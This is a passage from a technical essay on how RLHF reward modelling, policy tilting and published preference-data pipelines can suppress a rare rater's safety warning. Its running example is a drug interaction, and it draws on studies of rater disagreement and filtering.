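A more direct approach is to ask raters how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that an ordinary rating scale is inadequate for this because a 5 doesn't mean five times as much as a 1. They instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters judged conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic data set, producing a public collection of more than 25,000 judgements. The raters reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice.

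Their theory concerns how to weigh one prompt against another, rather than one rater against another. They consider a single preference, which they interpret as the developer's. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question of style. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each question but disagree about which model to release, because one cares more about the medical question. Their comparisons would be identical, so no method that uses only comparisons can always choose the right model. Least-squares fitting does choose it, given enough willingness-to-pay data covering every prompt and response.

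One experiment compared DPO with a version that fits the reported amounts by least squares. It used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which whole model they preferred. The least-squares version favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the least-squares version was right 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent.

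A second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and took an existing reward model's scores as the truth. The new method achieved 50 per cent higher average reward, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. But the labels here were exact, which human reports never are. When Whitfill and Slocum trained the same model on their human data, the benefits were smaller:

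| Measure | DPO | Least squares on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with raters | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agrees on substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agrees on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The method was right about as often as DPO overall, but it did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as one would hope. The experiments still don't closely match the medicine example. A panel of five would usually include no one who knew about the interaction. In the researchers' example of a high willingness to pay, the rejected response is a spreadsheet error message, so a large amount may often indicate a broken answer rather than a dangerous one. Nobody paid anything, either, and stated amounts are easy to exaggerate.

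Whitfill and Slocum's method of putting raters on a common scale could also shrink a rare warning. They divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of all her amounts. Suppose a rater reports differences of 1 unit, in either direction, on 999 pairs and a difference of 100 on one dangerous pair. The warning itself raises her standard deviation from about 1 to about 3.3, so it enters the data as about 30, which is still far more than a single vote. Raters who only ever report differences of 1 unit have a standard deviation of about 1, so their amounts hardly change. In the medicine example, 20 such warnings would then total about 600 against 980 for the majority, and A would win, although the original amounts favour B by 2,000 to 980.

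### When only a few prompts involve the danger

A warning about one prompt among many has little effect on training, even if every rater agrees with it. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 involves a serious danger, and the reward model scores the worse response 5 points higher than the better one. The loss on that comparison is 5.007, which adds about 0.0005 to the average. The model could offset this by widening the reward gap on every other comparison from 2 to 2.004, even though the wider gaps would have no practical benefit.

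A reward model uses the same parameters to score responses to every prompt, so a change that improves its scores on common prompts may worsen its scores on a rare one. Training usually first reduces the errors that contribute most to the average loss. A large network may eventually fit the rare comparison too, but a developer can't easily tell from the average loss whether it has.

Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of this deterioration may reflect poor generalisation, since the examples were outside the training data. Nothing suggests that the 27 per cent were especially dangerous. The result does show that the average loss can fall steadily while the loss on a substantial minority of prompts rises.

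Shared parameters can even reverse a preference that every rater holds. Suppose a reward model's only input is an answer's friendliness, on a scale from 0 to 3, which it multiplies by a single learned weight. There is one answer at each level. Every rater prefers the friendlier answer in five of the six possible comparisons, but they all prefer the level 1 answer to the level 2 answer, which omits a vital warning. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a weight of about 1.28, so the model scores the level 2 answer about 1.28 points above the level 1 answer.

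In this toy case the model's only feature does not register the missing warning, and adding a second feature would solve the problem. But the theorem by Ge and co-authors, as Halpern and colleagues present it, also covers models with many features and a broad class of losses that includes Bradley-Terry. Such a model must fit all the comparisons with one set of weights. Some differences between responses dominate the fit because they occur often or are large in the feature space, and a unanimous preference can depend on a difference that hardly affects the total loss.

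The theorem establishes that such cases exist but gives no estimate of how common they are. It also assumes that the features are fixed and only the final weights change. Developers often train the features too, so a network can learn to represent a missing warning if enough comparisons depend on it. Rare dangers may not appear in enough comparisons for this to happen. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that the failure also occurs in classes of model richer than linear scoring.

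### How policy training widens a gap

So far the errors have been in the scores. Users meet the policy, and policy training can turn a moderate difference in score into near certainty. If training reaches the optimum of the objective with the KL penalty, the new probability of each response is proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(β r(y))

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the setting that permits a larger departure from it. Halpern and colleagues call β the tilt strength. (Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the same formula with β standing for the weight of the penalty, so that a larger β there means a smaller departure.)

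For two responses, the formula multiplies the starting odds by e raised to β, the tilt strength, times the reward gap. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. The gap in the medicine example is 3.89, so the odds in favour of A become 49 to 1 when β is 1 and 2,401 to 1 when β is 2. Small errors in the gap grow in the same way. A gap of 0.2, which might be due to chance in which raters took part, gives odds of 55 to 1 when β is 20.

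At a tilt strength of 1, the policy in this example writes B 2 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed for this kind of match in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They observed that maximising reward with no penalty would make a model give only the majority's preferred response, and they called this disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". The ordinary KL penalty prevents complete collapse but generally doesn't produce a match, because the result still depends on the starting odds. If the starting model had favoured A by 9 to 1, training at the same tilt strength would raise the odds to 441 to 1. Xiao and colleagues proposed a different penalty that makes the policy's probabilities match the reward model's preference probabilities.

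Halpern and colleagues cite later studies in which training further amplified majority views and reduced the variety of responses. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 that keeps a single reward but limits how strongly the policy is optimised for it. This evidence is mostly about diversity, and a model can lose variety without losing a safety warning. Matching preferences would work poorly in the medicine example, since it would give the safe answer to a random 2 per cent of users and the dangerous one to the rest. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for matters of opinion with no single correct answer.

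Raising the tilt strength from 1 to 2 only slightly increases the share of users who receive A, from 98 per cent to 99.96 per cent, but it has a larger effect on what developers can learn next. If they collect new comparisons by sampling two responses from the trained model, about one pair in 26 will contain both A and B at a tilt strength of 1, and about one in 1,200 at a tilt strength of 2. Most pairs would contain two versions of A, so a rater who knew about the interaction would have no safe answer to choose.

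## How published training pipelines remove disagreement before training

In the calculations so far, we assumed that every rater's choice reaches the reward model, but in published pipelines many do not. Developers tend to hire raters who agree with them, pay for only one judgement per pair, reduce the judgements to a single label when they collect several, and discard pairs or raters with too much disagreement. These steps are mostly meant to remove mistakes, but they can also remove a lone rater's warning about a drug interaction.

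Public documentation of these pipelines is incomplete. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Most of the detail comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards add nothing about how it selects raters or filters their preferences, and Chalkidis found nothing about filtering preference data in Google's documents on Gemini or Alibaba's on Qwen. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only that outside platforms manage the people who choose between outputs. The evidence therefore comes from the closed developers' older papers and from newer open data sets, and it cannot show what OpenAI or Google does today.

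### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), to screen candidates, OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of prompts and responses, some of them sensitive, and measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. They looked for about 75 per cent agreement on both flagging sensitive text and comparing responses, though neither cutoff was strict.

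A pharmacist who shares the researchers' views on everything except drug interactions would pass this screening, since hardly any test items would involve pharmacology. A candidate whose values differ from theirs on many subjects might fail, and the data would then lack her objections. The test could also favour a minority, since OpenAI wanted people who readily notice sensitive content. It also asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to judge offensive speech about, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The final team was probably more alert than a random sample of the public to harms the researchers had already thought of.

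Instructions can keep a well-chosen rater from objecting. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The labelling form separately asked whether each response gave harmful advice, but Chalkidis found no mention of any special use of those answers, so the reward model apparently learned only from the rankings.

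Some developers screened for agreement, but Anthropic's 2022 team picked its most prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes a more direct influence on human annotators. Existing reward models rank the responses first, and the annotators use that ranking as initial guidance. This saves time, but a hesitant annotator may defer to the ranking, which comes from models trained on earlier judgements.

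### One label per pair

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could label more comparisons. When two labellers judged the same pair, they agreed 72 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious, that rate would mean that about 17 per cent of labels went against the majority view. An objection from 2 per cent of raters would account for a small share of those labels, and with one label per pair there is no way to tell which ones.

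Labeling each pair once still preserves the objectors' share across many similar pairs, so the reward gap stays at about 3.89. The developer loses only the ability to see that raters disagreed, because no pair has two opinions to compare.

One label per pair still seems to be usual. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a data set with four judgements per pair, two of them from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. To imitate typical RLHF data collection, it trains on one of the four judgements, drawn at random. It then tests the reward model against the majority label, so a model that had learned a correct minority objection would score worse.

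Repeated judgements are expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, consider pairs on which between 30 and 70 per cent of raters prefer a given response. Estimating that share with a 10 per cent margin of error takes 28 to 97 judgements, depending on the share and the confidence required. At Lambert's lowest price, the judgements cost at least $28 per pair. Even a panel of 97 would have a 14 per cent chance of missing all of the 2 per cent who object to answer A.

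### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers who collect several judgements per pair often keep only the majority's choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) say that earlier public preference data sets either had one annotator per pair or merged several annotations into a single label. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent deployments use majority labels and dismiss the lost detail as noise.

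Suppose three randomly chosen raters judge answers A and B about the medicines. B gets the majority label only if at least two of them belong to the 2 per cent who object to A. The chance of that is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012

or 0.12 per cent. With five raters, B needs three votes, and the chance is about 0.008 per cent, or one in 13,000. A larger panel therefore makes the objection rarer in the training data, because the majority label keeps no count of the votes.

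The table shows the percentage of training labels that favour the objectors' answer under different rules. In the last column, the developer keeps only pairs on which all three raters agree.

| Share who object | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Unanimous three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.12% | 0.008% | 0.0009% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
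| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 22.9% |

With the 2 per cent minority, the reward gap in favour of A rises from 3.89 with individual labels to 6.74 with panels of three and 9.46 with panels of five. At a tilt strength of 1 and equal starting odds, the trained policy would favour A by 49 to 1 with individual labels, about 840 to 1 with panels of three and about 12,900 to 1 with panels of five.

Majority labels also change the voting rule that the reward model approximates. A response's Borda score averages the share of raters who prefer it to each opponent. If panels are large enough for the label always to match the majority of the population, each share becomes 1 or 0, whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and the average becomes the proportion of opponents that the response beats by a majority. Ranking responses by this proportion is called the Copeland rule, and Halpern and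 colleagues note that applying majority labels before the Bradley-Terry fit produces it.

Answer C, the friendly one with the warning, does worse under this rule. If the three answers are equally common in the pool, A wins both its contests until half of raters object, compared with a third under Borda. The threshold for small panels is in between, at about 39 per cent with three raters and 41 per cent with five. If 40 per cent of raters object, C ranks first with three raters per pair and A ranks first with five.

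Majority voting helps when disagreement comes from carelessness. If each rater picks the wrong response by accident 10 per cent of the time, the majority label from three raters is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's summarisation data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

### Dropping disputed pairs and outlying raters

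*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) documents NVIDIA's exclusions in unusual detail. At least three people rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, on a scale from 0 to 4. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another, and its vendor removed annotations from people who consistently had low agreement with others. The team then dropped a pair of responses if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either one still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10 per cent of the samples. In total, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 on a standard measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, partly because the team also clarified its guidelines.

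Suppose two lay raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data set give answer A a 4 and a pharmacist gives it a 0. The disagreement brings in two more raters, and 96 per cent of the time both are lay readers who also give it a 4. The pipeline keeps only the three closest ratings, which are then all 4s. The answer stays in the data set without the pharmacist's rating and looks as though everyone liked it. NVIDIA trained its HelpSteer2 reward models by least squares, so if her rating had been kept, training could have captured how bad she thought the answer was, within the limits of the scale. Zhang and colleagues worked with NVIDIA to publish the excluded ratings separately from the main release, and found that most of the disputes reflect differences in taste or interpretation.

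NVIDIA used the next data set in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Nano. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better), with no zero. The team kept the three closest judgements, dropped the pair if these differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. Raters who preferred different responses could be within 2 points of each other only if they chose −1 and 1. Three judgements that include both values average one third or minus one third, which rounds to 0. The team did not train reward models on pairs rated 0, so the training data excluded every pair for which the three retained raters disagreed about which response was better.

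According to Wang and colleagues, a large disagreement suggests that the task was overly subjective or that raters had missed important considerations. In the medicine example, 98 per cent of the raters missed an important consideration, and dropping the pair means that the reward model can't learn it from that pair. Each rater also wrote a sentence or two to justify her choice, so a pharmacist could have explained the danger, but a preference label doesn't include the explanation.

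A single vote that neither response is valid also removes a pair. A pharmacist who found both answers dangerous could therefore keep the pair out of training, but her vote would not teach the model what was wrong with them. The team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses as well. (NVIDIA adds synthetic safety data elsewhere, so its models do get other training on danger.)

The simplest agreement filter keeps only unanimous pairs. If each of three raters has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to A, the filter drops 5.9 per cent of pairs, including 99.99 per cent of those on which anyone objected. Among the pairs that remain, the odds in favour of A rise to 49³ to 1, or about 118,000 to 1, and the reward gap triples to 11.68. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which extends reward modelling beyond text, used a similar rule. It removed 15 per cent of its samples because the annotators, a small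 group of PhD students, could not agree on the preferred output.

Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's 2022 team filtered comparisons by stated strength, excluding those in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference. If the pharmacist thought an answer could kill someone, she would choose a stronger option, so her vote would be kept even if the other raters disagreed. The team then gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight, so it still discarded how strongly she felt.

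### Estimating which raters to trust

Instead of dropping outlying raters, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is and weight her choices accordingly. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this by adding a trust value to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(trust of k × (r(A) − r(B)))

Training fits the trust values and the scores together. Raters who usually agree with the scores get positive values, and those who answer at random get values near zero. A rater who consistently disagrees with the scores gets a negative value, so the method treats each of her choices as evidence for the response she rejected.

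This works well against sabotage. In one simulated robot task, three of four experts were reliable and the fourth consistently gave reversed judgements. The method reached a success rate of about 85 per cent, while ordinary training stayed near zero.

However, the scores that define agreement come from the raters themselves. All raters start with equal trust, so the larger side sets the direction of the scores, and later updates reinforce it. The method found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, but in none of the runs with one reliable expert and three adversaries. Even without malice, three lay readers who consistently preferred answers without warnings would produce the same kind of data as the three adversaries, and the method would reverse the pharmacist's votes.

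A pharmacist in a real pool is usually safer than this, because she has one trust value for all her work and agrees with the others on most subjects. Suppose the basic formula is used and every pair she judges has a reward gap of 3.89. If she opposes the scores on 2 per cent of pairs, her trust value is 1, and her warnings count like anyone else's votes. If she opposes them on 25 per cent, perhaps because the developer sends her many medical questions, it falls to 0.28. At 50 per cent it is zero. The more of her work concerns the subject she knows best, the lower her trust value, unless enough other pharmacists judge the same questions. Similarly, an expert in the simulations who reversed its judgements a quarter or half of the time got a trust value near zero or slightly above it.

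Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single value per expert cannot capture expertise that depends on context. Their experiments used simulated judgements and no language models, but they cite two 2026 methods that weight human feedback on language models by estimated reliability. One infers a consensus and scales its updates by agreement.

### What developers gain by filtering

Many judgements are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0 per cent of the time. Consistency was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one response much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. In the main study, the researchers removed 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Keeping answers from people who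 were not reading would add a lot of noise and probably very few warnings.

Conflicting records may also harm a reward model more directly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes early experiments in which mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format.

Lin and colleagues tested a filter experimentally. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's 2022 preference data and used it to calculate the reward gap for every pair. They then kept the pairs with the largest gaps, ignoring which response was ahead, and trained a new reward model on those alone. Their mathematical argument is that a single label is a better substitute for many when raters' preferences are strong, and about equally strong from pair to pair. GPT-4 compared the resulting language models' responses with the ones that human raters had chosen in the original data:

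| Language model | Win rate, all data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best filtered subsets contained 40 to 60 per cent of the data. Keeping less than about half generally made results worse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference. Filtering did not reduce ordinary safety; for Llama 2, the win rate on the harmlessness part of the test rose from 85.9 to 93.4 per cent.

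This is good evidence for filtering, but not for removing dissent. The filter uses only the size of the reward gap, so it mostly removes pairs whose two responses get similar scores. It would treat a pharmacist's vote for B and a lay reader's vote for A the same way, and with a gap of 3.89 it would probably keep both.

A small score gap can also mean that the first reward model has not yet learned the difference that matters. If it had learned nothing about the interaction, it would give nearly the same score to two equally friendly answers, one with the warning and one without. The filter would then discard the pair that could have taught that difference. For Llama 3, Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses, which carries a related risk because one missing sentence may be the only difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Lin and colleagues measured average win rates on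 512 samples, which would be unlikely to detect such a loss.

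## What studies of rater disagreement found

An agreement filter does little damage if raters disagree mostly through carelessness or over style, but more if some of the dissenters have noticed a danger. Researchers have tried to find out why raters disagree by reading disputed pairs and by collecting a hundred judgements of an item instead of the three a developer would buy. Others have compared models trained with and without the disagreement.

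### What divides raters in chat data

After NVIDIA's exclusions from HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues analysed the dataset's individual ratings together with those in MultiPref. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters who could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. They called a difference of 1 point slight and anything larger significant.

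A pair counted as diverging if the raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, raters diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. If significant preferences are required on both sides, the figures fall to 11 and 15 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues drew up ten categories of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each data set. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each set to check that they applied the categories consistently, and reached moderate agreement. The table gives each cause's share of the diverging pairs. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

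| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
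| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements are about harmless things. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and raters split between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75 per cent of the disagreements. They conclude that raters usually disagree because they want different things, and that developers are wrong to treat dissent as noise. That seems right, but it doesn't show that many dissenting raters are warning of harm.

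Refusals on safety grounds contribute to 16 per cent of the disputes in MultiPref, or about 6 per cent of all its pairs, and to none of the disputes sampled from HelpSteer2. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap, since MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A dispute about safety need not involve a high-stakes objection. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says that physical discipline is not acceptable. The dissenter in such a pair may also be objecting to the refusal, so the 16 per cent may include complaints about too much caution as well as too little.

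A missing warning about a drug interaction would more likely count as an error. Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect and that raters may disagree about how much they matter, which describes the pharmacist's situation well. But their example is a wrong answer about a number theory algorithm, and their figures don't separate errors like that from dangerous ones.

The researchers also could have missed the pharmacist's objection altogether, because they inferred the cause of each disagreement by reading the two responses, without asking the raters. A reader who knew no more pharmacology than the lay raters would see a warm answer and a plainer one, and record a disagreement about style.

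The samples are also small. Suppose 100 MultiPref pairs, about one in a hundred, each contained a danger that 2 per cent of raters would notice. With four raters per pair, at least one rater would object on about 8 of them. On the other 92, the raters would seem to agree unless something else divided them. The 8 pairs would make up 0.2 per cent of the roughly 3,900 diverging pairs, so a random sample of 100 diverging pairs would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them. The taxonomy is therefore good evidence about most disagreement but could easily miss rare warnings.

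### Safety data with a hundred raters per item

Larger panels solve part of this problem. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use three to five raters. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), they asked a large, deliberately diverse group to judge conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the smaller of the dataset's two collections, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The larger collection has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

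Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for the way they had worked, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such a filter would normally keep the pharmacist, who reads carefully and objects to only a few answers. A panel of the remaining 104 raters has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one person from a 2 per cent minority.

Two votes out of 104 could be mistakes. DICES makes them easier to interpret because its raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to specific questions about each conversation. One group of questions asks whether the conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, and others cover hatred, misinformation and political controversy. A rater who answers "yes" has therefore stated what kind of harm she sees, which a pairwise record leaves out.

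In-house experts also graded the degree of harm in the 350 conversations. They judged more than 40 per cent benign and divided the rest about evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme. Researchers can use these grades to check whether an expert considers a conversation extreme when only one rater objected to it, which they can't do with the MultiPref labels alone. This check would work less well for the medicine example, because only about 7 per cent of the conversations, or some 25, are on medical topics, and an expert on safety policy may know no more about drug interactions than the raters do.

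In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. To get borderline cases, they had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, graded from innocuous to plainly harmful. An algorithm then selected the 150, taking 84 per cent from the five middle grades and 1 per cent from each extreme. The raters disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. Because the prompts were chosen for their ambiguity, the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to how much raters would disagree about prompts from ordinary use.

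Li and colleagues found that features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limits these figures, since most of the variation lies between prompts. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while men and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

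These results suggest that recruiting a demographically balanced panel would not by itself do much to catch rare objections, at least for judgements of this kind. Recruiting better-educated raters would not obviously help either, although their lower ratings may have been the right ones. Li and colleagues measured empathy, moral values and familiarity with AI, but not whether a rater knew anything about the subject of a particular prompt, which is what distinguishes the pharmacist. Their raters also judged requests without seeing any answers, so everybody would give a harmless question about two medicines a low rating, including someone who would object strongly to answer A.

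### When raters contradict themselves

Large panels show how many people object, but not whether the same people would object again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a preference. They draw on sixty years of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse. In 1964, he found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related, apparently because many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway.

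Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. One rater scored the same ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers collected 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these reflected no preference, and that in another 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever seemed salient. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

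Raters' scores varied with a prompt's wording even when the danger was grave. PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that ask for essentially the same thing in different words. When the same rater scored both prompts in a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. An objection can therefore be rare in the records even though many raters would make it if the wording made the danger clearer.

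Ghafouri and colleagues then studied the effect of dropping the less consistent raters. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each rater's scores within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly. The researchers interpret a ratio near or above 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

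The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Across all raters, the ratio and the average score correlated at −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would therefore make the panel more sensitive to harm, which is evidence against the idea that filtering always removes objectors. The filters that developers have published mostly compare a rater with other raters, so they risk removing an expert who objects alone. A filter that checks whether a rater agrees with herself should favour that expert, provided that she objects whenever she sees the danger.

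However, the ratio can also be high because the prompts themselves differ. A pharmacist might score five prompts about medicines 10, 10, 10, 10 and 90 because she recognises a serious danger in the last one. If her scores on other subjects have a standard deviation of about 20, her ratio for this theme would be about 3, which would count as marked instability. Each rater's overall ratio is an average over about 23 themes, so this one theme would raise hers by about 0.09. That is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, and could easily move her into the half of raters that the filter removes.

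The same problem affects the correlation with strictness. A rater who condemns every prompt on a theme gets a lower ratio and a higher average than one who condemns only the one dangerous prompt. Some of the raters who look permissive and unstable may therefore simply be selective.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but that figure seems to include verdicts that changed when they kept only the less consistent raters. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 prompts was harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the verdict changed on 17 prompts (11.3 per cent) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts,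 or 18.7 per cent. Some verdicts would also change with any half of the raters, because most of the prompts are borderline.

Even so, a filter that changes the verdict on one in nine borderline safety questions has a substantial effect, though it is less clear whether it improves the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they describe the benefit for reward models as an open question. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict which raters will be inconsistent, so developers can't screen for inconsistency when hiring.

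Showing raters the same item twice is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of items adds about 5 per cent to the cost of annotation. Suppose that 20 of a thousand raters choose B because they notice the drug interaction, and that the other 980 miss it but choose B by accident 2 per cent of the time. B then gets about 40 votes, half of them objections and half accidents, and nobody can tell which are which. If everyone judges the pair again, the 20 objectors repeat their choice, while only about 0.4 of the other raters can be expected to choose B by accident both times, so almost everyone who chose B twice would be an objector.

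Asking a rater to compare the same two responses twice won't show whether an objection is a warning or a matter of taste, since a rater who dislikes A's tone will also choose B both times. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related point that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, and they will still disagree for a reason unrelated to the quality of the responses.

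### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident about pairs on which raters disagree. They trained two Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One was trained on majority labels and the other on every rater's individual label. For each of 500 held-out pairs, they calculated the probability that the model assigned to the response it scored higher.

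| Type of pair | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better response | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Raters diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Most raters call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The result with majority labels is unsurprising because those labels don't record how the votes split. The second column is harder to explain. A Bradley-Terry model that fits individual labels perfectly would assign the favoured response a probability of 0.75 in a three-to-one split and close to 1 when the raters were unanimous. In the experiment, training on all the labels made the model less confident about every kind of pair, but it was still as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. It seems to have learned roughly how often raters disagree without learning which pairs they disagree about.

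The likely reason is that these pairs were new to the model. Fitting the labels on a disputed training pair is fairly easy, but to be less confident about a new pair, the model has to predict from the text that people will disagree. Its confidence was clearly lower on ties, so the problem is specific to disputes.

A probability of 0.663 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.68, and 0.669 to a gap of 0.70. A policy trained on these rewards at a tilt strength of 5, with equal starting odds, would favour one response by about 30 to 1 in the first case and 34 to 1 in the second. Keeping every label reduces the gaps, but training the policy hard enough will still produce an equally one-sided model.

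Training on all the labels did not improve accuracy. On MultiPref, the model trained this way agreed with individual raters 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for the model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 67.8 and 68.3 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have a slight reason to keep using majority labels.

Models that Zhang and colleagues fitted to HelpSteer2's numerical scores by least squares did somewhat better. With aggregated scores, the average gap between the two responses was 1.57 where raters agreed, 1.22 where they diverged and 0.86 where most called it a tie. But the gap was larger, at 1.34, on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, where a small gap is most desirable.

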